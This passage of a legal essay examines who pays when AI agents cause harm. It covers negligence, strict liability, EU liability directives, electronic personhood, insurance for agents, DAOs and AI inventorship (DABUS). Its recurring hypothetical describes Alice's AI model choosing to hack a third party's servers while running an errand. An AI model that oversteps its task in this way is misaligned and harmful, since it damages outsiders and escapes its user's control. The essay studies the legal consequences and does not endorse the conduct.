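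Seng and Tan are more optimistic about proof. They note that a claimant can ask the court to order disclosure of how the system works. Courts can also apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets them infer carelessness from the accident itself when the defendant controlled what caused it. With detailed logs, they think, an investigator can find the component responsible and put the burden on whoever was in charge of it. In Alice's case, though, the logs would lead to the model, which had chosen to hack the server, and would not show whether its developer had trained it carelessly. Seng and Tan are more convincing when they add that agency law would be no easier to apply, because deciding whether a program had acted within its authority would require the same technical inquiry.

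### Liability without fault

A legislature could impose *strict liability*, which does not depend on fault, so that Z would not have to find a careless party. In one version that IMDA describes, the law would name a group, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer, and victims could claim from any of them. In another, one designated firm would pay first and then recover shares from the rest. Z would be paid before the companies, which have lawyers and access to the logs, settled the technical argument about causes.

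*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) is a common-law precedent for liability without proof of negligence. A landowner's reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the owner was liable for letting something dangerous escape. Some of the working group found the comparison with an errant agent useful, while others hesitated to class AI agents with dangerous things. The comparison is weak for a calendar assistant, but stronger if the assistant starts hacking servers.

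The main objection to strict liability is that losses from software can spread without natural limit, so liability for them might deter firms from offering agents at all. Strict liability would also treat a developer that tested thoroughly the same as one that didn't, and might make users careless. The group's possible compromises included capping damages, restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, and cutting off liability after one or two steps in the chain of harm. A less drastic option is to keep negligence but presume certain facts in the claimant's favour.

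The European Commission proposed something like that last option in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes liability for defects in AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so the directive would not have covered the cost of Moffatt's ticket or the shop's surplus kettles.

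## Whether AI systems and software organisations should be legal persons

When an AI agent causes a loss that nobody can trace to a careless developer or user, the victim bears the loss under negligence law. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the machine itself liable.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The idea of electronic personhood grew out of worries about liability. According to Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), AI's growing role in commerce prompted the European Parliament's legal affairs committee to call civil liability for damage by robots "a crucial issue". On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last, which Chesterman quotes, was "a specific legal status for robots in the long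 run". At least "the most sophisticated autonomous robots" would become electronic persons, "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt with third parties independently.

The Parliament's resolution was not binding, since the Commission proposes EU legislation. Its suggested features of a "smart robot" included at least a minor physical support, so a delivery robot could have qualified, but the kettle shop's purchasing program probably could not have.

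In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics replied with an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots and argued that no existing kind of legal status would fit one. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, including rights to dignity and pay. A company needs people to represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, ultimately needs a human trustee.

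The worry that legal personhood would give robots human rights is weak, because companies are legal persons and have no right to dignity or a salary. Chesterman makes the general point that a legal system either recognises a person or doesn't, but can give that person many or few rights and duties. The comparison with companies is a bigger problem for the Parliament's idea, since a robot has no board that a court could summon.

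The Commission never proposed the new status. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could and should be held responsible for the harm these systems caused. In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position and agreed, in a further resolution on liability for AI.

### What a legislature could do

Chesterman has little doubt that a state could make an AI system a legal person. States have given legal personality to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" "signifies what law makes it signify".

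Theories of the company support the same conclusion, with one exception. On the *aggregate theory*, a company is a shortcut for a group of people who could instead have made many separate contracts. This theory hardly applies to a robot, which isn't a group of people. On the *fiction* and *concession* theories, a company is a person because the law chooses to treat it as one, usually for some practical end such as encouraging investment. Chesterman thinks these theories come closest to what legislatures and courts do, and they would extend to AI easily enough. The *realist theory* holds that companies are real entities before the law recognises them, which suggests that some things deserve legal personality whether or not it is useful.

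Chesterman's article distinguishes between two kinds of argument for personhood. An *instrumental* argument appeals to its effects, such as getting victims paid. An *inherent* argument appeals to what the system is, for instance that nobody can tell it from a human being. He finds that writers often present instrumental arguments but use examples that depend on inherent ones. The 2017 resolution may do the same. If the aim is to compensate people, it is odd to start with the most sophisticated robots, since simple robots can also injure people and companies are legal persons without having any intelligence. The Parliament did have one instrumental reason, though, because a victim will find it harder to trace a sophisticated robot's behaviour to a human mistake.

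Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* that software can gain the practical abilities of a legal person under current American law through a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business entity. In Chesterman's description, someone sets up the company, adds an AI system as a member and resigns. Chesterman calls the reading of the law behind this method "somewhat tortured". Bayern leaves constitutional rights aside. He also remarks that a robot that ignored the law might go unnoticed for some time, because nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording a deed to land.

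The economist Shruti Rajagopalan thinks precedents of this sort prove less than they seem to. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she reviews two thousand years of non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body) to the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic charitable endowment) and the river. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

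This seems right about the idol and the river. When a court declares a river a legal person, someone still has to speak for it, and the declaration mostly determines who. Bayern's company would have no one to speak for it.

### A defendant with money

Personhood would at least give victims someone to sue. When Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers, the developer, the provider and Alice could each say that they had taken reasonable care, but if the assistant were a legal person, Z could sue it directly. Personhood might also extend vicarious liability. A robot that was a legal person could perhaps commit a wrong, and the kettle shop might then be liable for the robot's wrongs as it is for the storeman's.

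A court would still need a rule for deciding when the assistant was liable. If the rule were negligence, someone would have to work out what a reasonable assistant would have done in the same situation, which would restart the technical inquiry. If the rule were strict liability, the legislature could just as easily impose it on Y. It could also make shops liable for their robots by statute. Chesterman thinks people often overstate the gaps in existing law.

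Any serious scheme for making AI assistants legal persons must also provide them with assets or insurance, because a judgment against an assistant with no money would be worthless. Suppose Y registers each customer's assistant as an electronic person and gives it $1,000. If an assistant then causes Z $500,000 of damage and Z wins in court, Z collects only $1,000. Y, which designed the assistant and earns the subscription fees, pays nothing more.

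The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised roughly this concern in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), objecting that electronic persons would shield the humans responsible. Chesterman expects the same, because firms would have an incentive to move their risks onto the new persons.

Company law has long faced this problem. Investors in a limited company can lose only what they put in, and legislatures accept that creditors may lose money because the rule encourages people to start businesses. As safeguards, a company must warn people by including "Ltd" or something similar in its name, and a court can occasionally "pierce the veil" and make the owners pay. Chesterman accepts that legislatures could devise similar rules for AI. He adds that if a human was manipulating the system to escape liability, the system probably did not deserve to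 be a separate person.

Supporters of personhood can also reply that the law should require more than $1,000. It could require a minimum capital for every electronic person, or insurance, as it does for cars. But Zucca argued in November 2026 that such entities cost almost nothing to create and that one defect can affect many of them at once, which makes these replies harder to defend.

A capital requirement is hard to set because agents are so cheap to create. A firm can start ten thousand in an afternoon and abandon the ones that run up debts. Requiring every agent to hold $10,000 would make this expensive, but the kettle shop would have to lock up the same amount for a program that saves it an hour a week. The law would also need a way to count agents. Seng and Tan point out that software may consist of several smaller programs, so an assistant that starts five helpers for one errand might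 need one deposit or six.

Shared defects are a bigger difficulty for insurance. If 100,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50,000 loss in a given year, and the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, worth $5 million, and can cover them by charging $50 an agent plus its costs. But if all the agents run on the same model and an update makes them all fail in the same week, the claims come to $5 billion. Premiums set for ordinary years would fall far short. The minimum capital would too, since 100,000 deposits of $10,000 make $1 billion, enough to repay each victim a fifth of the loss.

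A developer might go bankrupt over the same $5 billion even without electronic persons to shield it, so the shared defect isn't an argument against personhood alone. But personhood could change whose assets are available. The developer wrote the update and was best placed to test it, so it would be perverse to let it escape liability while the victims divided up the deposits of its customers' agents.

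If a legislature solved these problems with compulsory insurance, it would hardly need to create electronic persons. Chesterman observes that if awards came from a central fund, this would be more like an insurance scheme, and "personality" would be a mere formality. Car insurance compensates people injured by cars, although cars are not legal persons.

The hardest case is still the program that keeps running on a public blockchain after everybody has left. No one remains to insure it or register it as a person, so a scheme that relied on registration would miss it. But the program may hold cryptocurrency, and a rule letting courts seize it would help victims. Maritime law has a model in the action *in rem*, in which a creditor sues the ship itself and the court can sell it to pay the debt. The creditor doesn't need to show that the ship is a legal person. However, a court would find it easier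 to detain a ship than to move coins without the private key.

Chesterman sees no great obstacle to prosecuting an AI system if it had a legal status like a company's, but he doubts that a fine would deter it. Fines deter companies, when they do, because human managers want to avoid them. A fine would influence an AI system only if someone had programmed the system to maximise its money. The authorities can also already recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence.

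The Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for AI as a radical option in a July 2025 discussion paper, but did not propose it. Hoel and Aguirre opposed the idea in November 2026. Personhood seems to do little to compensate victims that strict liability and compulsory insurance could not do, and unlike them it creates a risk of evasion.

### Organisations run by software

The argument looks different for a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), because a DAO usually has people in it who hold tokens and vote on proposals. Smart contracts carry out the result. Werbach, Micheler and Kremer recount in *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations* that the founders of DAOs at first meant them to operate entirely outside the legal system. The best-known early example, The DAO, launched in 2016 as a collective investment scheme, and a hack soon put a substantial share of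 all Ethereum tokens at risk. DAOs now manage tens of billions of dollars.

Some courts have treated DAOs with no legal form of their own as partnerships, whose members are liable for the debts without limit. Suppose 500 people hold tokens in a DAO that lends money, a bug costs its customers $3 million, and the DAO has $200,000. The customers could sue one wealthy token-holder for the remaining $2.8 million, even if she had voted only twice. Many DAOs therefore use a conventional legal entity, such as a Cayman foundation or a Swiss association, to deal with the outside world and protect the members.

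Some American states have gone further and created special legal forms. Vermont provided for blockchain-based LLCs in 2018. Wyoming followed with an act that took effect on 1 July 2021, which *The Decentralised Autonomous Organization* describes as the first to fully recognise a DAO as a legal entity. Lawyers disagree about whether these forms were necessary. In the volume that Werbach and colleagues edited, Nina Raiser argues that they help DAOs avoid being partnerships and are more flexible than general-purpose forms. Bayern replies that the law of organisations should stay neutral about technology, and that the ordinary LLC is adaptable enough.

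In his 2019 Berlin talk, Allen used the image of a body without human organs, which he reused in the title of his article *Bodies Without Organs* (Allen, 2021). Company lawyers, especially in Germany, call the board and the members' meeting a company's organs because the company acts through them. In a DAO, scripts would do some of that work. But a group can act together without being a legal person, as an ordinary English partnership does when it buys stock and hires staff. In the Berlin abstract, Allen does not settle whether a DAO is a legal person or ought to be.

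Allen returned to the subject in a chapter with Peter Hunn for the same volume. Werbach and colleagues report that the two suggest treating legal and technical properties as "organisational building blocks". A founder might, for example, take limited liability from company law and automatic vote-counting from code. Under this approach, a DAO could exist with or without legal personality. Werbach and colleagues contrast this chapter with one by Kelvin Low and Edmund Schuster, who are more sceptical of DAOs and argue that centralisation and opacity benefit a firm in ways that a DAO's transparency cannot replicate.

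Legal personality for a DAO, as for a robot, can leave victims with a claim against an empty treasury. But it also gives the DAO's members the protection that company law already gives shareholders, and the aggregate theory explains quite well why they might have it. A single AI agent has no members to protect, so any limit on liability from its personhood would protect the firm that built or uses it.

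### Inventors and authors

Legal personhood could allow an AI system to be rewarded as well as blamed. *When Code Creates* (Ha, Teh and colleagues, 2024), Allen's joint report on the question of reward, deals with inventions and works that an AI system generates by itself, as distinct from those that a person makes with AI as a tool.

The leading dispute concerns DABUS, an AI system created by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. From 2018 he applied around the world for patents on a fractal-shaped food container and a flashing emergency beacon, both of which he said DABUS had invented. He named DABUS as the inventor but claimed the patents for himself, because a machine cannot own property. Patent offices and courts in most places rejected his applications. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court overturned the decision, and the UK Supreme Court ruled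 in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of an application first.

Thaler's claim did not depend on making DABUS a legal person. His supporter Ryan Abbott, a law professor, wrote that letting AI systems own patents would have "significant costs and no obvious benefits". Making DABUS a legal person would not have won the case either. A company is a legal person and can own a patent, but it can't be an inventor because existing law reserves that role for human beings. If a legislature made DABUS a legal person and changed nothing else, DABUS could own a patent assigned to it but still could not be named as the inventor.

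Thaler also failed on ownership. The UK Supreme Court held that the Patents Act contains a "complete code" on who may obtain a patent, and that owning the machine does not qualify anyone under it. On that reasoning, an invention with no human inventor belongs to nobody. Some commentators fear that this will discourage investment, while others doubt that AI systems need the incentive of a patent, since they cannot appreciate it. Ha and colleagues set out possible reforms, such as treating the people responsible for the system as inventors, or naming the AI as inventor and giving the patent to a human. British copyright law already does something similar by treating the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, so the work can have an owner without the computer having any rights.

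The law has changed since then, but not towards recognising AI systems as inventors. In February 2024, the American patent office issued guidance on how much a human must contribute to an invention made with AI. According to *The human denominator* (Li, 2026), the office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and reaffirmed that only humans can be inventors. Singapore's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026) covered copyright and patents and ran until 22 October.

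Ha and colleagues call AI systems "machines without legal personality, capacity or rights" and say that no jurisdiction's existing law lets them own patents. Allen shares responsibility for that sentence, which puts him in agreement with Chesterman about current law but not on either side of the argument about what the law should become. In the foreword, which he signed alone, Allen says that the report does not advocate specific policies. He also describes an era in which "non-human agents play an increasingly active role" in creating and inventing. The phrase need not imply legal personhood, since an agent in that sense is only something that acts.
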